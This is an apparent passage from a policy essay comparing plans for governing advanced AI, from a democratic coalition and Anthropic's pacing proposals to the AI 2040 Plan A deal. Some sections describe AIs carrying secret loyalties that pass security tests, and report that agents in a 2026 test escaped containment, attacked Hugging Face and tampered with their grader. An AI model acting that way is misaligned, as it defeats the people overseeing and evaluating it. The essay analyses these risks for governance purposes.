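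The choice of scale matters more, because counting in orders of magnitude treats every tenfold increase as equally valuable. Replacing a dictator with a committee of ten would then be worth as much as extending representation from 800 million people to all of humanity. Few people would accept this as a measure of fairness. If each person's say counts equally, the step from a hundred million people to eight billion is about 79 times as large as the step from one person to a hundred million.

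For moral diversity, though, the claim is stronger than it first appears. Suppose one person in a million holds a neglected view that turns out to be important. A ruler picked at random almost certainly wouldn't hold it. Among a hundred million people picked at random, about a hundred would, and the chance that none did would be practically zero. Adding everyone else would bring in hardly any new views.

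But the citizens of a few democracies are not a random sample of humanity. Moral views cluster by religion, language and history, so a view common in Ethiopia but rare in rich countries could be missing from the coalition, no matter how many people the coalition represented. And if only a hundred people in a hundred million held a view, they would lose every vote unless someone protected minorities or persuaded the majority.

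People also want a vote so that they can protect their own interests. The coalition's voters might, between them, hold every moral outlook on Earth and still prefer policies that made them rich at the expense of the 7.9 billion people outside. Forethought's figures don't measure that danger, which the assurances to outsiders are supposed to address.

Forethought's more practical reasons for a limited coalition are better. The United States is unlikely to give up enough power for a global democracy, and insisting on one might lead it to build AGI alone. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. Only 31 percent thought so in the countries most likely to join the project. Opinions about national government are an imperfect guide to how people would vote on controlling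 an AGI, but the difference is large. The 31 percent is also a reason not to assume that today's democracies will stay democratic for as long as the project lasts.

### Seizing the project from inside

The gain of eight orders of magnitude lasts only while the people's representatives control the project. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take power, including in an established democracy.

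The most straightforward way for a project's director to seize power is to replace people with machines that obey only the director. OpenAI's staff brought Altman back in 2023, and staff could also bring down a director who tried to seize power. Once AI systems did the employees' work, Sutskever and Brockman's objection to Musk, that he could end up with absolute control over AGI, would be correct, because employees could no longer stop the project by leaving.

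Someone with access to the training process could also build an AI with a secret loyalty. Davidson and his colleagues give the example of military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. In a multinational project, the AI might follow the board's votes for years while waiting for an instruction from one engineer or one government. Since the AI would help build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Inspecting each new model would help little if the inspectors relied on the previous model to do it.

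In the third method, which needs no hidden loyalty, senior people could keep the most capable model to themselves and use it for planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design before their colleagues knew what it could do. A board that meets monthly would struggle to stop a faction that gained years of technological advantage between meetings.

A member government could also use these methods against the coalition. Forethought argues that if one government became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it. They could outvote it, but its soldiers could seize any data centres on its territory. Spreading the computers over several countries would help, as would a technical lock that required several governments to approve any change to the AI's instructions. The lock would be only as reliable as the people who built it, and a copy of the AI smuggled out earlier might not have it.

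*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes remedies that include rules against using AI to seize power, audits for secret loyalties, and access to the most advanced systems for several parties. It also advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one developer's AI could not compromise all of those systems.

If a coalition stops all rival AI projects, its members can't ask another company's superintelligence to inspect their own, because they will have forbidden anyone else to build one. The coalition could try to restore some independent checks by having several member countries train separate systems under common limits. But each of those teams could then break away and race ahead, so the coalition would have to police its own members as closely as it policed outsiders. This would be a reasonable tradeoff to avoid a dictator, but it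 would give up some of the safety that stopping rivals was meant to provide.

### An interim government

Forethought proposes a fixed term for the first project instead of having it design a permanent world government. There would be a binding agreement to renegotiate the arrangement after a certain number of years, by which time people would have thought longer about the problem and could ask a superintelligence for advice. The founding democracies would write the AI's first constitution, but they would not be entitled to keep it, or the values in it, forever.

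The model is Intelsat, the organisation that governments created in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Its first agreements were explicitly interim. The United States, through a company named Comsat, began with about 61 percent of the votes. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, reduced American control even though the United States had led the technology from the beginning.

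But the United States had good reasons to compromise. A satellite call needs a ground station at each end, so no country could run a global network alone, and European governments were starting to develop their own satellites. The leading members of an AGI project might have no such reasons when their term ended. If the intelligence explosion had gone as Forethought fears, they would no longer need anyone else's cooperation, and they would have spent the term making sure nobody could build an alternative.

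Intelsat's members had hoped to have permanent terms in force by 1970, but the talks ran late and the interim arrangements continued. If an AGI project had the same default, whichever government liked the interim terms best could keep them by refusing to agree to anything else.

A stricter agreement could penalize delay. If the deadline passed without a new treaty, the AI's constitution might, for example, strip the largest members of their extra votes or limit the AI to keeping existing services running. The members would have to adopt this rule before any of them was strong enough to remove it. They would also have to decide whether the ban on rival projects would end at the deadline too. Ending it could restart the race, but keeping it would leave the interim government with its most important power and no mandate.

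## A democratic lead and a slower frontier: Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have proposed a milder plan than Forethought's coalition of democracies, which would stop every rival AI project. Democracies would keep China's AI projects a year or two behind, without closing any Chinese laboratory by force, and would use part of that time to build their own AI more carefully. Some of this is already happening, unlike the pivotal act or the AI Nanny. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2026 Anthropic let outside evaluators work inside the company.

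### The entente

Amodei described the political goal in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about what AI could do for health and poverty. A coalition of democracies, which he called an entente, would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making machines from its adversaries. It would use its AI to gain military superiority, and share the benefits of the technology with any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the holdouts would become isolated and eventually prefer to stop competing. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed, leaving the democracies without a serious rival.

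Like the Baruch Plan, Amodei's entente would use a lead to secure an agreement that nobody else competes, but the coalition would never have to give up its superior AI.

Max Tegmark, who had earlier imagined the gatekeeper, replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that the entente strategy depends on its members being able to control what they build. He called the competition a suicide race because, if nobody can control AGI, whoever finishes first loses along with everyone else. In his view, the American and Chinese governments each have a selfish reason to stop their own companies from building AGI, since neither wants to lose power to a machine. Each could impose binding safety standards at home and still benefit from narrower AI tools. The two could then press other countries to follow.

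Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor how he would find out he was wrong. Tegmark's proposal also has a gap, because a government will restrain its companies for selfish reasons only if it thinks AI is hard to control. Officials who agree with Amodei that careful builders can manage the risk would see an opportunity to get ahead.

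### Keeping China behind

In *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" in the most capable models if they acted at once. Anthropic wanted a lead of that size, and estimated that American models were then at least several months ahead.

China has excellent researchers and plenty of electricity, so the plan targets its supply of chips. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

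Chinese companies partly make up for the shortage by smuggling chips or renting them in foreign data centres. American export law does not cover such renting because it regulates sales, not remote use. The companies also copy American models by opening thousands of fraudulent accounts, collecting the models' answers, and training their own models on them, a method called distillation. Anthropic wants the American government to stop these practices and to promote American AI abroad so that Chinese companies find fewer customers.

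If this works, Anthropic expects that China won't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. It also expects the lead to attract allies, whose support would extend it further. If governments do nothing, the company expects Chinese models to trail American ones by a few months, spread through cheap data centres in poorer countries, and strengthen China's military hackers.

Anthropic uses "lock in" to mean making the lead secure, which is much less than fixing anyone's values permanently. It also denies that the competition has a point at which one side has won. But it expects AI to speed up work on chips, biotechnology and better AI, so that a lead in one produces a lead in the others. People who think the first builder of superintelligence will become unbeatable expect the same process. Anthropic does not say what would stop a growing lead from becoming decisive.

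### What the lead would be worth

The lead is easier to picture as a difference in the length of task each side's AI could complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR first estimated that the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR's January update, put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days.

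At that rate, a 365-day lead equals 2.8 doublings, so the leader's AI could complete tasks about 7 times as long as a rival's AI could. With a 730-day lead, or 5.6 doublings, the tasks could be about 48 times as long.

| Doubling time | Ratio after 12 months | Ratio after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's first estimate) | 3.3 | 11 |
| 131 days (METR's January 2026 estimate) | 7 | 48 |
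| 65 days (if progress were twice as fast again) | 48 | about 2,300 |

The last row is hypothetical, but METR has given a reason to consider it. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributes roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI helping with the research. METR used a different index to measure this, so halving the doubling time is only a guess at the effect on time horizons.

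The measurements are rough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as 12 hours. On METR's trend, a rival one year behind would then manage tasks of about an hour and three-quarters, and a rival two years behind about 15 minutes. But METR's range for the same model runs from 5 to 66 hours. That 13-fold uncertainty is larger than the roughly sevenfold difference a one-year lead makes.

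METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with figures from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark suggests. At the stricter standard of 80 percent success, OpenAI's horizon on its own work also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend predicts. If these findings are right, the figures of 7 and 48 overstate the practical difference.

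Even an accurate ratio would be a poor measure of power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that a country needs minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers to turn a better model into a fleet of drones, and that China may be stronger in several of these. Anthropic partly agrees, saying that a country could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster. The Harmon committee did not expect a Soviet surrender even with the atomic monopoly, a more lopsided advantage than any in the table.

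A lead in AI would matter most where a single discovery is enough to give one side an advantage. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and combine them into attacks. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, its government could have used those flaws to break into American systems before anyone fixed them. A year's lead might decide which country can break into the other's power stations, without reducing the threat from the other's missile submarines.

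### Spending the lead on safety

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called it untenable to stop AI or even slow it substantially. By September he had changed his mind about slowing it, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and a test at OpenAI in July had gone badly wrong (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents in the test escaped the closed environment meant to hold them. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them.

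Amodei adds that slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous ones. Now, he thinks, an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps, not necessarily in order:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees. They check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did.
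2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei suggested that the third step might include a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he compared this limit to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and thought it was barely achievable.

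As Bauschard recounts, Amodei argues that without a deal with China, the democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, since otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Anthropic's programme combines export controls, which lengthen the lead, with a slowdown in which the companies use some of that lead to work on safety.

But a coalition can't use the same months of its lead for both safety work and military leverage. If American models are a year ahead and their makers use six months of that for alignment research, then on METR's January trend, the ratio between the lengths of the tasks each side's models can complete falls from about 7 to 2.6. A coalition that used its whole lead for safety would have no military advantage left, and it could keep the whole lead only by taking no time to be careful.

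Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on self-improvement and a slower pace. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic had already imposed a 14-day wait on itself and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei also said American models were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Two waits of 90 days, or three of 60, add up to about six months. The United States would lose less time than that, because people and older models could keep working during the waits, but a few generations of waiting could still use up much of its current lead.

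Amodei therefore still wants the export controls, and supports three bills to strengthen them. He continues to reject a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. Only the first of these reasons depends on China. thezvi would like him to say whether he would accept an indefinite pause that bound everyone, because his answer would show how much his case depends on the other two.

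### The accord of 29 September

Anthropic can slow itself down, but only a government can make its competitors do the same. President Trump rejected a slowdown soon after the September essay, saying that whoever wins AI wins. On 29 September, however, he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories' companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company developing frontier models should have internal controls on what its models can do, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that receives everyone's reports.

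The accord's outside evaluator comes from Amodei's first step but is weaker, because the accord doesn't promise the evaluator access like an employee's. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which is a small part of his second step, but they did not agree to limit the rate of progress. None of the accord's four layers addresses China, though Trump separately set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

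The accord is voluntary, and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting with Trump without signing it. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new legal duty, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own examiner.

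### Who sets the pace

Antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to make less of something or to make it more slowly. Holland & Knight warns that American courts treat a bare agreement to restrict output as illegal whatever its motive. Courts would be more likely to allow companies to fund safety research together while each sets its own timetable. The agreement with the least legal risk therefore doesn't include a slowdown, which is why Amodei wants the government to mediate or to waive the rules.

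Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues more broadly that new companies could not afford to comply with the rules and that established ones would share the market. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Accenture, another evaluator, will receive $1 billion from Anthropic over five years.

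Amodei replies that a law should bind every leading American company, including unwilling ones, and that self-regulation by big technology companies shouldn't be trusted as a complete solution. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. The cartel charge fits some of his proposals better than others. Audits cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and an antitrust waiver would let rivals discuss things they now have to decide separately. The waiting period, if it worked like Anthropic's own, would bind whoever had just built the most advanced model and give everyone else time to catch up, which would hurt Anthropic if it is ahead. Critics who think Google has overtaken Anthropic suspect that Amodei wants the rule so that Anthropic can catch up.

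The political scientist Dave Karpf objects less to the rules than to who is proposing them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself when Anthropic is winning that competition. In his newsletter, Karpf observes that Amodei's worry led him to write the essay but not to delay selling shares to the public. He also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, because banks listen to supervisors only since the government can punish them, and METR has no power to punish anyone.

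METR's work at Anthropic supports Karpf's argument. Amodei had promised that the company would not redact findings merely because they were unfavourable. In November, METR published its report on the pace of research, from which Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster, which may be true, and METR still published a conclusion that many readers found alarming. But the public had to trust that conclusion without seeing the removed evidence, and Anthropic decided which evidence was too sensitive to publish.

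A regulator with legal powers would fix this but create another problem. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it off. An American agency would at least answer to courts and Congress. But it would also be the first to learn which company was about to pull ahead, and it could decide how long to hold that company back.

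### The view from Beijing

The coalition's rules would most affect people who have no vote in it. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's Global Times wrote that Amodei wanted to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology and exclude China from governing AI.

The charge is partly right. Anthropic openly wants to limit how much compute China can get and to deny Chinese companies customers abroad. It says it respects the Chinese people, that its quarrel is with an authoritarian party, and that it wants to talk to Chinese experts about safety. But it says these talks go best while the United States is far ahead. Baruch offered the Soviet Union much the same order, with the American advantage first and the agreement afterwards.

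Anthropic replies that the alternative is worse. The Chinese state already uses AI to censor, watch and repress its citizens, and better AI would reduce its need for human enforcers. That is a good reason not to want the Chinese government to lead in AI, but it doesn't show that Beijing would accept being kept behind. Bauschard argues that it might not, citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, which warned that China could move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed the Americans were close to AGI. Announcing a plan to make a lead permanent gives Beijing a reason to act early.

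The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that risks as large as those Amodei describes would fall on everyone, including countries outside the coalition, so one coalition should not decide alone how to manage them. The institute wants the United Nations to start work on verification, and a body with wider membership to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. Such a body would be fairer to outsiders, but the United States and China would both have to accept its inspections, and Anthropic's plan is designed for a world in which they refuse.

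### If the lead became decisive

*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. A government would race only if it believed that the winner could overpower every other state. If that is true, rivals have reason to attack before the race is over, and the racers have reason to neglect safety. The winner's own citizens would also be in danger, because whoever controlled a machine that could defeat the Chinese army could also ignore Congress, the courts and the voters. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China would do better to cooperate, and that each would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

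Amodei shares much of this fear. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he named the Chinese Communist Party as the most likely to use AI to take power, but he also listed democratic governments and AI companies, though he admitted that including the companies was awkward for him. Companies like his own run the data centres, know the models best and could try to manipulate the many millions of people they talk to every day. He wanted democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies, with strict limits on surveillance and propaganda at home.

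Those limits depend on somebody being able to enforce them, and under Anthropic's plan many parties still could. China would keep its army, its nuclear weapons and its own AI companies. Taiwan could withhold chips, and the Netherlands could withhold the machines that make them. The leading American laboratories would be only months apart, so a president who wanted to misuse one company's AI would have to contend with the others. A lead of a year or two would not necessarily create a singleton. The plan also takes far less power than policing every chip on Earth, because it relies on customs officers, prosecutors, and companies that can spot fraudulent accounts.

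The modesty of Anthropic's proposals is a weakness if even one unsafe superintelligence would be fatal. Export controls delay a Chinese project but don't prevent it. If an American company reached superintelligence in 2028, a Chinese one would follow in 2029 or 2030 and could build an unsafe system then. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be one of the best defences against carelessly built AI, but Yudkowsky expects no such defence to work. If Yudkowsky is right, the coalition would have to use its lead to shut the Chinese project down, which would require the kind of supremacy that Katzke and Futerman fear.

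The plan therefore avoids creating a sole ruler only as long as the world can survive several powers with superintelligence. It also assumes that the coalition will not try to make its lead permanent. In the meantime, democratic governments and a few American companies would set the norms, and a Chinese citizen who disliked those norms would have no more say than under the Communist Party. The 60 to 90 day wait would end automatically unless an agency extended it. The export controls have no expiry date, and Anthropic does not say what China would have to do to get the United States to lift them.

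## AI 2040 Plan A: a deal in which rivals can stop each other

Anthropic's plan would put the democracies ahead and depend on the trailing side never building anything fatal. Alternatively, the United States and China could each keep the ability to stop the other's AI projects. Dangerous projects would then fail wherever they started, and neither country would have to rule the world to stop them.

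### Deterrence by sabotage

During the Cold War, neither superpower dared to launch its nuclear missiles because the other could still destroy it in return. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a similar standoff for AI, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could hack the project first and bomb its data centres if that failed.

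Letting rivals stop each other takes much less power than a scheme in which one actor stops everybody. A country can wreck a data centre without being able to conquer its owner, and several countries can hold this power over one another at once. The doubts of Rendall and colleagues still apply, since a nuclear power might go to war if its data centres were bombed. But if the threat is believable, nobody starts the project, so no bombing is needed.

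The main weakness is that a government may not know when to attack. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that this problem is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A satellite can find a data centre, but it can't show whether the operator is using the chips inside to answer customers' questions or to train a superintelligence. And no one knows how capable an AI can become before it is too late to stop it.

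*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of a later plan, contrasts this with the radar stations that watch for nuclear missiles. Each side knows the other would see a launch. Deterrence would be much weaker if the only warning came from a panel of notoriously divided experts who had concluded that the enemy might have fired.

A government unsure of its rival's progress can wait too long and let the rival finish, or attack too early and start a war over a harmless AI system. Fear of attack also gives every government a reason to bury its data centres and keep its research secret, which makes its progress even harder to judge.

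### What the two countries would agree to

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has proposed a deal that would make those signs visible. Its best-known work, *AI 2027*, is a 2025 forecast with two endings. In one, the AIs wipe out humanity. In the other, Americans keep control of their superintelligence, under the command of a small committee of officials and company executives. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo recorded in July 2026, describes these endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

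That month the group published a plan for avoiding both, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, presents it as "the least bad plan we currently know of" and as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, a deal between Washington and Beijing delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance of anything like this happening. Even if it does, Kokotajlo cites a risk of total catastrophe of about 15 percent.

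Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal. The two countries would first declare where their AI chips are, and the whole world would stop training new models while those two countries negotiated. According to *Executive summary*, a short outline of the plan, training would resume only under a regime of "Total Research Transparency". AI companies would have to publish their methods and the activity of their research data centres, and rival companies, academics and foreign governments could check this information for signs of danger. Customers' conversations would not be published.

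Governments would also forbid the rapid AI self-improvement that could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. With a slower pace and published methods, companies in other countries could catch up. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists spreading power in this way among the plan's main aims. Each country would regulate its own companies and the other countries would check that it did, with no global regulator running the system.

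Even with the slowdown, change would be faster than at any time in history. By the mid-2030s the AIs in the scenario outperform top human experts, and the world pauses AI progress at that level until researchers solve alignment. Governments cap economic growth at one doubling a year by limiting compute and trading permits for it. Only 8 percent of Americans have jobs in 2036 and 2037, and a citizens' dividend supports the rest.

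Cheating would be possible, but the group estimates that about 99 percent of the computing power useful for AI progress sits in large data centres that their owners could declare. It worked through a case in which the Chinese Communist Party hides smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station, and concluded that such a project couldn't overtake the public ones within a couple of years, though it could achieve a great deal over decades. Kokotajlo argues that if the hidden 1 percent could reach superintelligence in two years, the other 99 percent could get there in months, which would make the present race even more frightening. That is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't make the deal safer.

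Each side would have to want the deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* argues that China is losing the race and so would benefit from an enforced tie. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China's leaders agree. American models are perhaps eight months ahead, but China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. Kokotajlo agrees that China's leaders probably think time favors them, but expects them to change their minds if the American lead in chips persists. Under the deal, the United States would give up its secret training methods but keep its lead in chips.

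Kokotajlo has since come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first. These companies now use perhaps half their compute for research and training, and he wants them to use 80 percent for serving customers and 20 percent for research. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese laboratories copy much of their work from American ones. If he is right, the democracies could slow down by more than their lead. Amodei thinks they can't do that without China's agreement.

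### Destroying each other's data centres

If the deal collapsed after several years, the race would resume with far more chips than before. Kokotajlo says a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that the harm depends on how dangerous the race already was. If an intelligence explosion is 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't be much worse. But if the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, the chips that piled up during the deal could cause a disaster that would not otherwise have happened.

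AI 2040 Plan A proposes giving each country the ability to destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal began, an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction. One method is to make chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. A cruder method, but one that is harder to cheat, is to build the new data centres where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's homeland. For example, the United States could put its data centres in Mongolia, and China could put its own in Canada. The staff would probably destroy the chips before the rival's forces arrived, which would achieve the same result.

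This is a safer form of sabotage than the one Hendrycks and colleagues describe, because both governments accept it in advance and nobody has to fire missiles at a site near Washington. But the threat works only if somebody would carry it out. Tom Davidson, who has published work on AI-enabled coups with Forethought, points out a difference from nuclear deterrence. A country that destroys its rival's chips must expect to lose its own, so it might prefer to let the rival cheat.

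Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen. He imagines a new American president who lets companies start AI self-improvement after some real progress on alignment. Other governments doubt the safety case but aren't frightened enough to ruin their own economies over it. The United States goes ahead despite their threats, and they can only hope that it was right about safety. He still thinks this is much better than the present race, because the world would have had years to study the evidence.

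Carrying out the threat would do more damage every year as more of the economy came to depend on the new chips. Kokotajlo sees this as an advantage, because both countries would have more to lose if the deal broke down. But the threat would be least believable in the late 2030s, when the AIs would be most dangerous.

A government might also use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety. *Is it Actually a Deal?* suggests that if China's economy depended less on AI than America's, China could gain by destroying both countries' chips. An unstable president might do it on impulse. Kokotajlo replies that the consequences should be severe enough to stop anyone from doing it over a tariff. That would deter most leaders, but not one who expected the other side to suffer more.

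Better algorithms would survive the destruction of the chips, as they would after a pivotal act, and under Plan A anyone in the world could read them. Plan A therefore also aims to slow research on algorithms. According to a comment below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the plan's authors has conceded that regulators would have to do most of the slowing, because publication alone won't discourage companies enough.

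Another commenter would rather criminalize spreading advanced AI knowledge and have China and the United States station officials in each other's laboratories. Kokotajlo is open to this, but thinks restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. It would also concentrate power, because if someone found a very efficient way to build superintelligence, only the two governments would know it. A reply to the proposal notes that each could then run it in secret.

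### No procedure for settling disputes

Open research would let governments see what AI research is under way, which is the part of the problem Arnold emphasises, but they could still disagree about whether that research was dangerous. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. This would be worth a lot of money, but it would also undermine safety tests, which examine a model before release. Chinese regulators approve of the research and American ones want a ban. The American president phones Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten each other and yell, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

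*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is only half a deal, because the plan details how the two countries could ruin each other but includes almost nothing on how they would settle an argument before reaching that point. The plan bans practices that most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe. International agreements usually aim to replace such contests of strength with rules, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes. *Is it Actually a Deal?* asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and doubts that either government would sign on those terms.

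Kokotajlo replied that his group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He thinks open research and mutual vulnerability would be better than the present situation even if governments had to improvise in each dispute. He may be right, but a government deciding whether to sign would still want to know what happens after the first serious disagreement.

The critique also suggests that the gap is no accident, because any procedure that satisfied the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China. If only two countries vote, nobody can break a tie, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

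The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem because a disagreement between the two countries stops the work. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve any training run above the lower of the treaty's two limits, and either side can refuse. Such runs may also use only methods on an approved list. In the Plan A scenario, the Chinese company can continue until somebody makes a strong enough threat. Kokotajlo's group could adopt the treaty's rule, but then each country could delay the other's most valuable industry simply by refusing approval.

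Many dangerous steps might also be too small to start a dispute. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a training method that makes its AI "smoother" to use. The American regulator has 200 employees, 50 of whom joined because they worry that an ocean data centre will harm fish. By the time the regulator's staff raise the matter, other companies have copied the method. A month later, slightly worse test scores suggest that the method may make AIs more inclined to scheme, and the president must decide whether to threaten war over this.

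The reader doubts that such a system could slow progress to less than half its normal speed, and would trust governments more to control physical objects. The reader therefore proposes destroying the chip factories, the machines that equip them and many of the existing chips. If the deal then failed, rebuilding might take 10 or 20 years. Kokotajlo thinks this could be as good as Plan A or better, but he worries that a secret project with 100,000 chips, too small to matter much in a world full of data centres, could decide everything if there were none.

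Kokotajlo's greatest fear about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. He hopes open research will help them, since rival companies would have a motive to expose each other's risks. He says anyone who finds that insufficient should support a complete shutdown, which his group calls Plan S.

### Government access to almost everything

To check how companies use their chips, governments would attach devices to the cables in data centres. *Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that governments could then read almost anything people asked an AI to do. This would matter much more than reading people's email does today, because the authors expect businesses, engineers and politicians to do nearly all their work through AI.

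The plan includes a privacy rule called zero data retention, under which an AI company keeps no record of a conversation. But according to the critique, the rule would cover little computing power.

| Protection for users | Worldwide cap, in H100-equivalents | Share of the total if every cap is full |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | 100,000 | 0.0001% |
| Probabilistic zero data retention | 100 million | 0.1% |
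| None | 100 billion | 99.9% |

The full protection would cover one chip for every 80,000 people. Only comparatively weak AIs would run under it, and people couldn't get around this by running an advanced model on their own machines, because the plan bans the release of further advanced models for download. The critique adds that the plan includes elaborate ways to keep the United States and China from leaving the deal, but none to make either country respect the privacy rule.

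Kokotajlo answered that surveillance would be worse under every other plan except a shutdown. Under Plan A, he said, more companies in more countries would at least compete to offer AI, and the public could see how they trained it. He added that the plan would still work reasonably well with a much larger private share and without the ban on downloadable models, although terrorists might then use those models to engineer a pandemic. If the plan can do without the strict caps, that is a good reason to drop them.

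Some readers thought the critique exaggerated the change, since the American government can already obtain conversations from AI companies. One replied that the government currently has to ask a company for records and give a lawful reason, whereas under Plan A it would have physical access to the data. The difference matters because a company can refuse an improper request or challenge it in court, and collecting the data through a device on a cable would bypass that safeguard.

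### The argument from the neighbouring plan

A commenter on the critique generalized the privacy problem. For any plan X that deals with the dangers of AI while keeping power spread out, the commenter argued, there is a plan X* that is identical except that it gives more power to the people who carry it out. Those people will always do better under X*, so they will choose it. Plan A without the privacy rule is an example of X*, and the commenter asked why China would ever agree to the version with the rule.

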